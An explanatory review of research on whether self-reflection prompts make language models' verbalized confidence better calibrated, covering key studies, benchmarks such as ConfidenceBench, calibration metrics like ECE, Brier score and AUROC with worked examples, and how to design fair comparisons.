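# Does self-reflection prompting improve the calibration of language models' stated confidence, and which dataset properties matter?

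## Stated confidence and self-reflection prompts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. If a user asks how likely its answer is to be right, it will write a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, give the example of a model that is asked "What is 952 – 55?", answers 897 and adds a confidence of 61%. Researchers call this stated probability of being right verbalized confidence. Self-reflection prompting is any instruction to examine one's knowledge, reasoning or answer before stating that number, with no further training of the model. It is hard to say whether such an instruction makes the number more trustworthy, because results differ between models and between sets of test questions.

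The answer 897 is correct, but one correct answer doesn't show whether 61% was the right confidence to state. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so it has to be measured over many answers. If a model is calibrated, about 61 of every hundred answers it marks 61% are right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Even a calibrated model's stated confidence can be of little help. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and a prompt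 can improve calibration without changing discrimination.

A model that is right nine times in ten is more useful if it states low confidence in its mistakes than if it states 95% confidence in every answer, because users then know which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to legal questions, where leading models have invented case citations with complete confidence, and to medical ones, where a lay reader cannot easily spot a wrong drug dosage. Developers can also use stated confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest that a system could respond to low confidence by routing the question to a stronger model, declining to answer, asking a person to review the answer or using more computation. Developers seldom publish calibration results, however. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports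 and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A model's confidence can also be measured from its token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote is the probability of the whole answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, note that the makers of leading closed reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering) generally give no access to these values. Token probabilities also depend on how a claim is worded, as Lin and colleagues argue, so a claim with many possible paraphrases can receive a low probability in each of them. Conversely, a false sentence can receive a high probability because its words fit together well, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown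 cows", an example from Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. In principle, a stated number avoids both problems, and anyone who can see the output can read it. It also requires no training, which *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) counts as an advantage with proprietary models and with models whose versions change quickly.

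### Origins, 2022 to 2023

The first models to state calibrated confidence in words were trained to do so. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 examples, each consisting of an arithmetic question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. They set the target confidence to GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question. This label is rough because it gives an easy multiplication such as 10 × 10 the same low confidence as harder multiplications. They kept the answers fixed and trained only the confidence.

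The model learned to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, and this skill carried over unevenly to other kinds of question. Performance was measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the model's stated confidence scored 0.220, and the token probability of its answer scored 0.374. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence. Stating the same confidence for every multiplication and division answer would have scored 0.153, slightly better than the model's stated confidence.

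Two months later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) described two related measures, both read from inside the model. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is shown a question it has already answered, its own answer, and the choice "(A) True" or "(B) False". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically sat near 50%; with examples it became reasonably well calibrated. In an early relative of the reflection prompt, Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own sampled answers, labelled as brainstormed ideas, before it judged one of them. This helped considerably on short-answer tasks and less on long ones such as writing code.

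The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that the model can answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues estimated it by sampling 30 answers per question and training an extra output on the model to predict the share that were correct. These predictions were very well calibrated on the kind of trivia used in training but often poorly calibrated elsewhere. They also considered asking the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and having it reply in steps of ten percent, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains.

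Within a year, asking models to state their confidence had become the standard method. By then, companies had tuned their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer and tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked such models for their confidence. They compared methods by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for a probability estimated from ten sampled answers. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.024 and 0.078. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence was only slightly better than the sampling estimate (0.234 against 0.256) when it gave only one guess.

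Tian and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step before it answers, and concluded that it does not improve stated confidence. Their results leave a little room for doubt, because chain of thought did worse than a prompt that asked for the answer and confidence together, whereas the chain-of-thought version had ChatGPT give its confidence in a second turn. ECE on trivia was lower with chain of thought (0.110) than with a plain two-turn prompt (0.131).

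Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results when they tested five models on eight datasets ranging from arithmetic to professional law. Most of the stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which may reflect how people write about certainty in the models' training data. Under the plainest prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's stated confidence was weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then compared five ways of asking for confidence, several of which prompt some form of reflection. None was best on all datasets and models, and the gains were smaller on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

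### Before the answer, after it, or over several rounds

Reflection prompts are easiest to sort by when they act. The earliest kind acts before the model answers, with an instruction such as "List the facts you need, reason from them, and only then answer." *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into stages. Asked what Jamaicans speak, the model first writes down relevant facts (most speak English; Jamaican Creole, or Patois, is also common). It then names sources for those facts, reasons over them and answers "English and Creole". Its confidence comes after the answer. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from the psychological finding that people who gather several facts before reasoning are less likely to anchor on the first one that comes to mind, and are less overconfident as a result.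 Reasoning models do something similar without being told to, so such a prompt may help them less.

Some prompts ask the model to reflect on an answer it has already given. A typical one is "How likely is the above answer to be correct?", which Xiong and colleagues used in a method they called self-probing. They reasoned that people find faults more easily in someone else's work than in their own, so they had the model answer in one chat session and rate the answer in another.

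The tone of the request can also vary. Mei and colleagues gave a reasoning model the reasoning and answer from a first pass and tried three instructions for the second. The mildest asked it to reason about its uncertainty, without suggesting that anything was wrong. The next told it to find flaws in the earlier reasoning. The strictest did the same but left out the confidence from the first pass, so the model could not rely on it. Because a neutral request and an order to find flaws are quite different treatments, a study of "reflection" that doesn't give the wording omits important information.

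Self-reflection can also run over several rounds, with the model checking its reasoning for gaps and revising its answer and confidence each time. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran up to five rounds of this self-critique, giving the model the results of all earlier rounds each time. Repetition adds a risk because the model bases each new judgment on its earlier output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports experiments in which a Llama model started with confidence and accuracy rising together but was more overconfident by the fifth round of self-improvement.

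Whether the model can change its answer during reflection matters a good deal for interpreting the results. Reflection before the answer can always change it, but reflection afterwards can do so only if the prompt allows it. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the model assesses its first prediction, explains possible errors and refines the answer. Zong and colleagues also let the model revise both its answer and its confidence. Mei and colleagues allowed only the confidence to change, because they wanted the model to focus on its earlier reasoning. They cited evidence that models switch between answers when prompted about questions on which they are unsure.

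If a model can change its answer during reflection, its calibration error can fall without it getting any better at judging what is right. Suppose a model attaches 90% confidence to everything and is right 60% of the time, a gap of 30 points. A prompt that raises accuracy to 75% halves the gap even if every confidence stays at 90%. Xiong and colleagues found something close to this when GPT-4, using chain-of-thought prompting, solved 93.6% of a set of mathematical word problems and attached 100% confidence to every solution. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was a near-ideal 0.064, but its confidence could not be used to tell which solutions were wrong. Revision can also hurt. On one of Zong and colleagues' datasets, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 65.1% to 62.9% accuracy after critiquing its own confidence, and its ECE rose slightly. The cleanest test of whether reflection improves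 a model's self-assessment therefore holds the answer fixed. Letting the answer change is closer to actual use for someone who wants a good answer and a reliable confidence.

### The benchmarks that recur

Research in this area often uses five datasets. TriviaQA has about 650,000 question-answer pairs gathered by trivia enthusiasts, and the model has to answer without a list of options. SimpleQA also uses open-ended questions to test factual accuracy. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps implicit. The standard example is "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires the model to compare when Aristotle lived with when laptops existed. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has multiple-choice questions that experts with doctorates consider hard. MATH has mathematical problems with open-ended answers, and researchers often use MATH-500, a harder selection, or MATH-Perturb,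 which alters the problems.

The five datasets differ in subject and in how often a blind guess is right, which is half the time on StrategyQA and almost never on SimpleQA. A stated confidence of 50% can therefore be accurate for a guess on StrategyQA but grossly overconfident for a guess on SimpleQA.

### Where recent models start without reflection

The effect of a reflection prompt has to be judged against the confidence a model states without one. ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, measures this baseline for 15 frontier models. It has 200 handwritten multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories, which are kept private so that no model can have trained on them. The spatial questions describe physical scenes, such as a marble placed in a mug that has a hole in the bottom and is then turned upside down on a table. In the mathematical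 questions, a single rounding error leads to a wrong answer. The word-lookup questions ask for details such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The questions in the last category ask for things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on a certain day.

The prompt has each model answer every question with a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, where 25 means a random guess among the four options. It doesn't include an instruction to reflect. Each model took the test three times. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made the models that refuse most on hard questions look better. A human volunteer also took the test once, with internet access and one minute per question. The main measure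 is the Brier score, on which random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
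| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The models' scores varied widely. Five of the 15 scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right, even though each of the five answered more than half of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst score, and nearly all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

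ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The comparison at the top of the table is a thin basis for this, because the two leaders' Brier scores agree to three decimals and both their Brier scores and their ECEs lie within the variation between runs. However, the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so Gemini needed its extra correct answers just to draw level. Further down the evidence is much clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right almost equally often, yet Gemini's ECE was about twice as large. Knowing how often a model is right does not tell a developer how far to trust its numbers.

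The stronger models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating 25% confidence but guessing correctly more often than 25% of the time. This is contrary to the hard-easy effect, the common pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, since 25 is the number it gives for a guess.

Other tests from late 2025 and 2026 show that ConfidenceBench, if anything, understates how poorly calibrated models are. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on exam questions that combine text and images. All eight models were overconfident on average. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by up to 59.6 points across the group. Higher confidence still generally went with higher accuracy, so stated confidence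 was informative even where it was badly inflated.

Results on forecasting are less favorable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on 300 prediction-market questions about events after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.120, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had comparable accuracy but an ECE of 0.395. Extra reasoning before the answer therefore does not guarantee better-calibrated confidence, although GPT-5 did somewhat better on ConfidenceBench at its standard setting than at its low one.

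High confidence in wrong answers is the most harmful part of the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents built on models from six laboratories. Of their 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence of 80 or more, and only 15 with a confidence below 50. A reflection prompt that only lowered confidence uniformly would shrink the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but these errors would be just as hard to tell from correct answers.

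## How calibration is measured

Several of the usual metrics are poor at distinguishing a reflection prompt that lowers confidence in every answer from one that lowers it mainly in the wrong answers. All the usual metrics use the stated confidence $c_i$ for each answer $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

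Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The formula requires confidence to match accuracy exactly at every level, across all the answers the model could give. A test has perhaps a few hundred answers, and if confidence can take any value, hardly any two of them will have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort answers with similar confidence into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

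Stated confidence is unusual because models use so few numbers. Across six models and three datasets, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses on the usual 0–100 scale. One or two bins then hold almost all the responses.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to show that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer one but much more overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a large departure from the diagonal may be based on only three answers.

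### Averages over bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The absolute value removes the direction of the error. For this reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap,

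$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i),$$

which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. If a reflection prompt turned ten points of overconfidence into ten points of underconfidence, ECE could stay the same, and only $G$ would show that anything had happened.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the gap in the worst bin:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_{b}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

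Guo and colleagues suggest maximum calibration error (MCE) for high-risk uses, where a good average offers little reassurance. MCE can differ widely from expected calibration error (ECE). *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, reports an ECE of 1.75% and an MCE of 20.04% for the same confidence scores. However, MCE is very sensitive to rare events. If a single wrong answer with 85% confidence is alone in its bin, MCE is at least 0.85, however good the other bins are.

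ECE and MCE both compare averages within a bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the bin from 80% to 90% has 50 answers at 81% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 answers at 89%, of which 40 are right. The model's confidence is nine points too low on the first group and nine points too high on the second, and it is higher for the less accurate group. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme case in which a wrong answer with confidence 1 and a right answer with confidence 0 produce an ECE of zero. This requires a single bin that spans the whole scale. With ten bins, the ECE would be 1.

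Narrower bins reduce the cancellation, but they contain fewer answers, so chance has a larger effect on each bin's gap. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, 16 are right on average, but chance can easily produce 14 or 18, and either result gives a gap of 0.10. Because calibration error uses the absolute value of each gap, these chance gaps add up across bins instead of averaging out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model, whose true error is zero. They drew a million samples of 200 answers each and computed the calibration error with 15 bins of equal width. The measured error was systematically large.

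Roelofs and colleagues found this bias most severe for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE would understate the improvement from a prompt that cured a model's miscalibration. Reflection may also spread confidence over more values. If a model's stated confidence is always 95%, all its answers fall in one large bin, where chance has little effect. The same answers spread over ten small bins will have a higher ECE by chance alone. ConfidenceBench also has 200 questions, and averaging three runs does not remove a bias present in each run, so part of every ECE it reports is probably due to chance.

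One remedy, which Roelofs and colleagues recommend, is to use bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths, although with stated confidence this means arbitrarily splitting answers with the same confidence between bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the usual estimate of squared calibration error needs samples in proportion to the number of bins, while a corrected estimate needs them only in proportion to the square root of that number. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with smoothing.

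The choice of ECE estimator, including the number of bins, can change the result by as much as the effects being studied. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) estimated confidence from a model's internal activations and obtained an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, on the same 842 answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the ECE of stated confidence with that of token probabilities and found that changing the estimator changed the difference by 0.004 to 0.027 on average. If a reflection prompt lowers ECE by 0.01 or 0.02, the improvement could therefore be due to the choice of bins.

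### Scores without bins

Macro-average calibration error (MacroCE) avoids bins altogether. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, average the shortfall from 100% over the $n_+$ right answers, average the confidence in the $n_-$ wrong answers, and take the mean of the two:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{y_i=1}(1-c_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{y_i=0}c_i\right].$$

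Wrong answers make up half of the MacroCE score, however rare they are. Si and colleagues tested the metric on temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single parameter without changing its answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the correction cut one system's ECE from 59.6 to 8.4 percentage points. MacroCE barely changed, from 47.4 to 47.7, because the correction had moved the system's confidence in both right and wrong answers close to its overall accuracy.

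With this formula, MacroCE cannot exceed 100 points. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 106.3 for stated confidence, so they probably omitted the factor of one half, and their values are not comparable with those of Si and colleagues.

MacroCE also has a serious fault as a target, because a prompt could improve a model's score by making it exaggerate. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and on one question its chance of being right is 70%. Its expected MacroCE is lowest if it states 100% confidence on that question. In general, a model minimizes its expected MacroCE by stating 100% wherever its chance of being right is above its average accuracy and 0% everywhere else.

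The Brier score has no such flaw. Its formula is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE lacks it: as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push its ECE toward zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. With accuracy $a$, that trick still leaves a Brier score of $a(1-a)$.

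The drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes several things together. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The equation is exact if all answers in each bin have the same confidence. Reliability is similar to ECE but uses the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and lower is better. Resolution is high when some bins are much more accurate than others, so confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

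Ghosh and colleagues used the decomposition on small open Qwen2.5 models. They compared stated confidence, after a statistical correction, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On the same 842 questions, with ten bins, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement was more informative, with twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right only 28% of the time, and most of the corrected confidences stayed close to that figure, which kept ECE low but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

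AUROC measures discrimination alone. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{y_i=1}\;\sum_{y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as the share of bets one would win by always backing the answer with the higher confidence. Ties count as half a win. They would matter little for token probabilities, but they are common in stated confidence, where a model may give most of its answers the same value, such as 95%.

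AUROC is based only on the order of the confidence scores, so a model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one gets a perfect 1, even though a reader would see little difference between the two numbers. The mix of questions also affects AUROC. If half the questions are easy and half are too hard for the model, it can score well just by telling the two kinds apart. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a comparison of English with African languages, addresses this by computing AUROC separately within ten bands of difficulty and averaging the results.

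### The same reflection on a hard and an easy dataset

Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions, gets 60 right and states 95% confidence every time. Reflection A lowers its confidence in every answer to 75%. Reflection B leaves the 60 right answers at 95% and lowers the 40 wrong ones to 55%. The model also gets 95% of the answers right on an easy test, again stating 95% confidence every time. Neither reflection changes any answers.

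| | Signed gap | ECE | MCE | MacroCE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard set, no reflection | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| Hard set, reflection A | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.2625 | 0.5 |
| Hard set, reflection B | +0.19 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.1225 | 1 |
| Easy set, no reflection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| Easy set, reflection A | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0875 | 0.5 |
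| Easy set, reflection B | −0.02 | 0.075 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.0175 | 1 |

On the hard set, A has the lower ECE, 0.15 against 0.25, although after A a user still has no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. After B, every answer at 95% is right and every answer at 55% is wrong. B loses on ECE because 55% is far too much confidence for answers that are never right:

$$0.4 \times |0 - 0.55| + 0.6 \times |1 - 0.95| = 0.25.$$

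By MCE, B is even worse than no reflection at all. The Brier score, MacroCE and AUROC all put B first.

Murphy's decomposition shows where the gains come from. The uncertainty term for the hard set is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 throughout. A reduces the reliability term from 0.1225 to 0.0225 and leaves resolution at zero. B leaves reliability at 0.1225 and raises resolution to 0.24. A developer could reproduce A's result without reflection by subtracting a constant from every original confidence, but no fixed formula could turn the original confidences into B's, because the originals were all identical.

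On the easy set, A does harm. The model was calibrated before, and now it is 20 points underconfident, with nearly double the Brier score. The general rule follows from two formulas that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, derive for a model with accuracy $a$ and the same confidence $q$ in every answer:

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q).$$

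On both metrics, the scores for $q = 0.95$ and $q = 0.75$ are equal at $a = 0.85$. Reflection A therefore helps on datasets where the model is right less than 85% of the time and hurts where it is right more often, even though the prompt has the same effect on the model's confidence in both cases. Reflection B is more robust, but on the easy set it still raises ECE from 0 to 0.075, while cutting the Brier score by more than half.

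Something like reflection A is a real possibility for models whose confidence starts near the maximum. When Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen models to state confidence as a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. Confidence that high has little room to rise, so on a hard dataset almost any prompt that changes it will improve ECE.

### What a fair test of reflection needs

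Kim and Kang compared stated and token confidence by keeping every answer and its label fixed while varying how they measured the scores. A researcher can test reflection the same way by recording each answer once, then asking the model for its confidence in that answer with and without the reflective instruction.

Even then, we should expect stated confidence to shift somewhat. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes an experiment that gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 two equivalent rewordings of the confidence question, with answers held fixed and no reflection involved. Confidence shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold. A reflection prompt therefore has to improve on the effect of simply rewording the question.

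A reflection prompt also has to do better than a prompt that is merely long, because any added text might change the model's stated confidence. Studies in other areas already control for this. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared written guidance for data-science tasks with guidance of the same layout and nearly the same length (within 1% in tokens) on setting up an office-supply station. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase repeated to match the original word count. In a test of reflection, the control might ask the model to restate its answer at similar length without judging it. Both the instruction and the model's output should match in length, because a reflective prompt usually produces far more output than a plain one.

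If reflection can change the answers, accuracy should be reported separately, because ECE can improve while accuracy falls. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives an example from conversations in which a user tried to persuade the model. After the user's turn, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but accuracy also fell, from 0.59 to 0.44. Average confidence dropped from 0.28 to 0.10, so the model was still underconfident by about 30 points. AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.729, an improvement that ECE does not measure.

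Yang and colleagues remove the effect of accuracy changes from the comparison by reweighting the answers. If accuracy rises from $a_0$ to $a_1$, each right answer in the second set gets the weight $a_0/a_1$ and each wrong one gets $(1-a_0)/(1-a_1)$, which restores the original proportions of right and wrong answers. For the model whose stated confidence is always 90%, the rise in accuracy from 60% to 75% halved ECE to 0.15. Weights of 0.8 for right answers and 1.6 for wrong ones return ECE to 0.30, which is correct because the model's confidence never changed. A stricter alternative keeps only the questions on which both answers are right or both are wrong. In their experiments, this retained a median of 78% of the data.

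These corrections often change which model appears better calibrated. Yang and colleagues compared models with and without extended thinking and found settings in which the weighting reversed the ranking by stated confidence in 60% of cases. Part of the calibration advantage that researchers have credited to thinking is therefore an advantage in accuracy. The same may be true of any reflection prompt that comes before the answer.

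A report needs at least ECE and AUROC, since neither measures what the other does, and the Brier score helps when they disagree. Each difference between prompts also needs an interval, usually from a paired bootstrap. The researcher draws questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's two confidences together, and recomputes the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

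Intervals are especially important when a model makes few mistakes, because each one then has a large effect on AUROC. In the experiment with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek made nine errors on 99 questions. Each error is in a ninth of the pairs of right and wrong answers used to calculate AUROC, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11. Averaging DeepSeek's stated confidence with its agreement across samples appeared to raise AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973, but the interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086, which included zero.

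Finally, the labels need checking, because a right answer that the answer key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. In the same experiment, a check by hand raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909. Automatic graders tend to err in this direction. When people reviewed 200 graded outputs for Ghosh and colleagues, all five grading mistakes were correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected over formatting. Strict grading has a similar effect. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, instead of also accepting answers that contained it or were contained in it, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average while confidence stayed the same. Such errors make any reflection prompt that lowers confidence look better than it is, because part of the overconfidence it seems to correct comes from the grading.

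## Confidence stated before, with and after the answer

The simplest reflection prompt shows the model its finished answer and asks how likely it is to be right. Unlike a prompt that asks the model to find flaws, it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong. How much it improves calibration depends on the baseline. Researchers have compared the confidence stated after reflection with the confidence a model states before it attempts the question and with the confidence it states together with its answer.

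Confidence before the answer and confidence after it estimate different things. *CALIBER* (2026), which calibrates reasoning models at both points, treats the first as the chance that the model will solve the question at all. The second is the chance that the answer it has now produced is right:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(y=1 \mid \text{question}), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(y=1 \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer}).$$

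If a model solves 70% of problems of one type, stating 70% confidence in each before it starts is calibrated. If it can then tell from its finished solutions which attempts went well, it might state 95% for two-thirds of them and 20% for the rest, and still be calibrated. ECE is zero both times, but AUROC rises from 0.5 to about 0.90. Seeing the answer should therefore mainly improve discrimination, and this benefit comes from the new information, whether or not the model reflects.

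### Before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after answering. Each model first saw only the question and was told to estimate its chance of solving it without trying to. It then worked through the question step by step. Finally, it saw the question with its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right, without solving the question again. Both confidence prompts tell the model to "reflect" on its confidence, but neither asks for written reflection. The test used 750 questions from TriviaQA, 500 problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles from RiddleBench.

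| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
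| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.456 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude gained most on mathematics. The confidence it stated before solving was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right. The confidence it stated afterwards had an AUROC of 0.791 and a Brier score more than a third lower. GPT-5.4 improved only slightly on mathematics, and its 95% intervals before and after solving overlap on every measure.

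On TriviaQA, ECE changed by less than 0.01 for both models, and the small rises in AUROC were within the intervals. The answer to a trivia question is usually a single name, so seeing it adds little to the information in the question. A worked solution gives a model much more information for judging whether it made a mistake.

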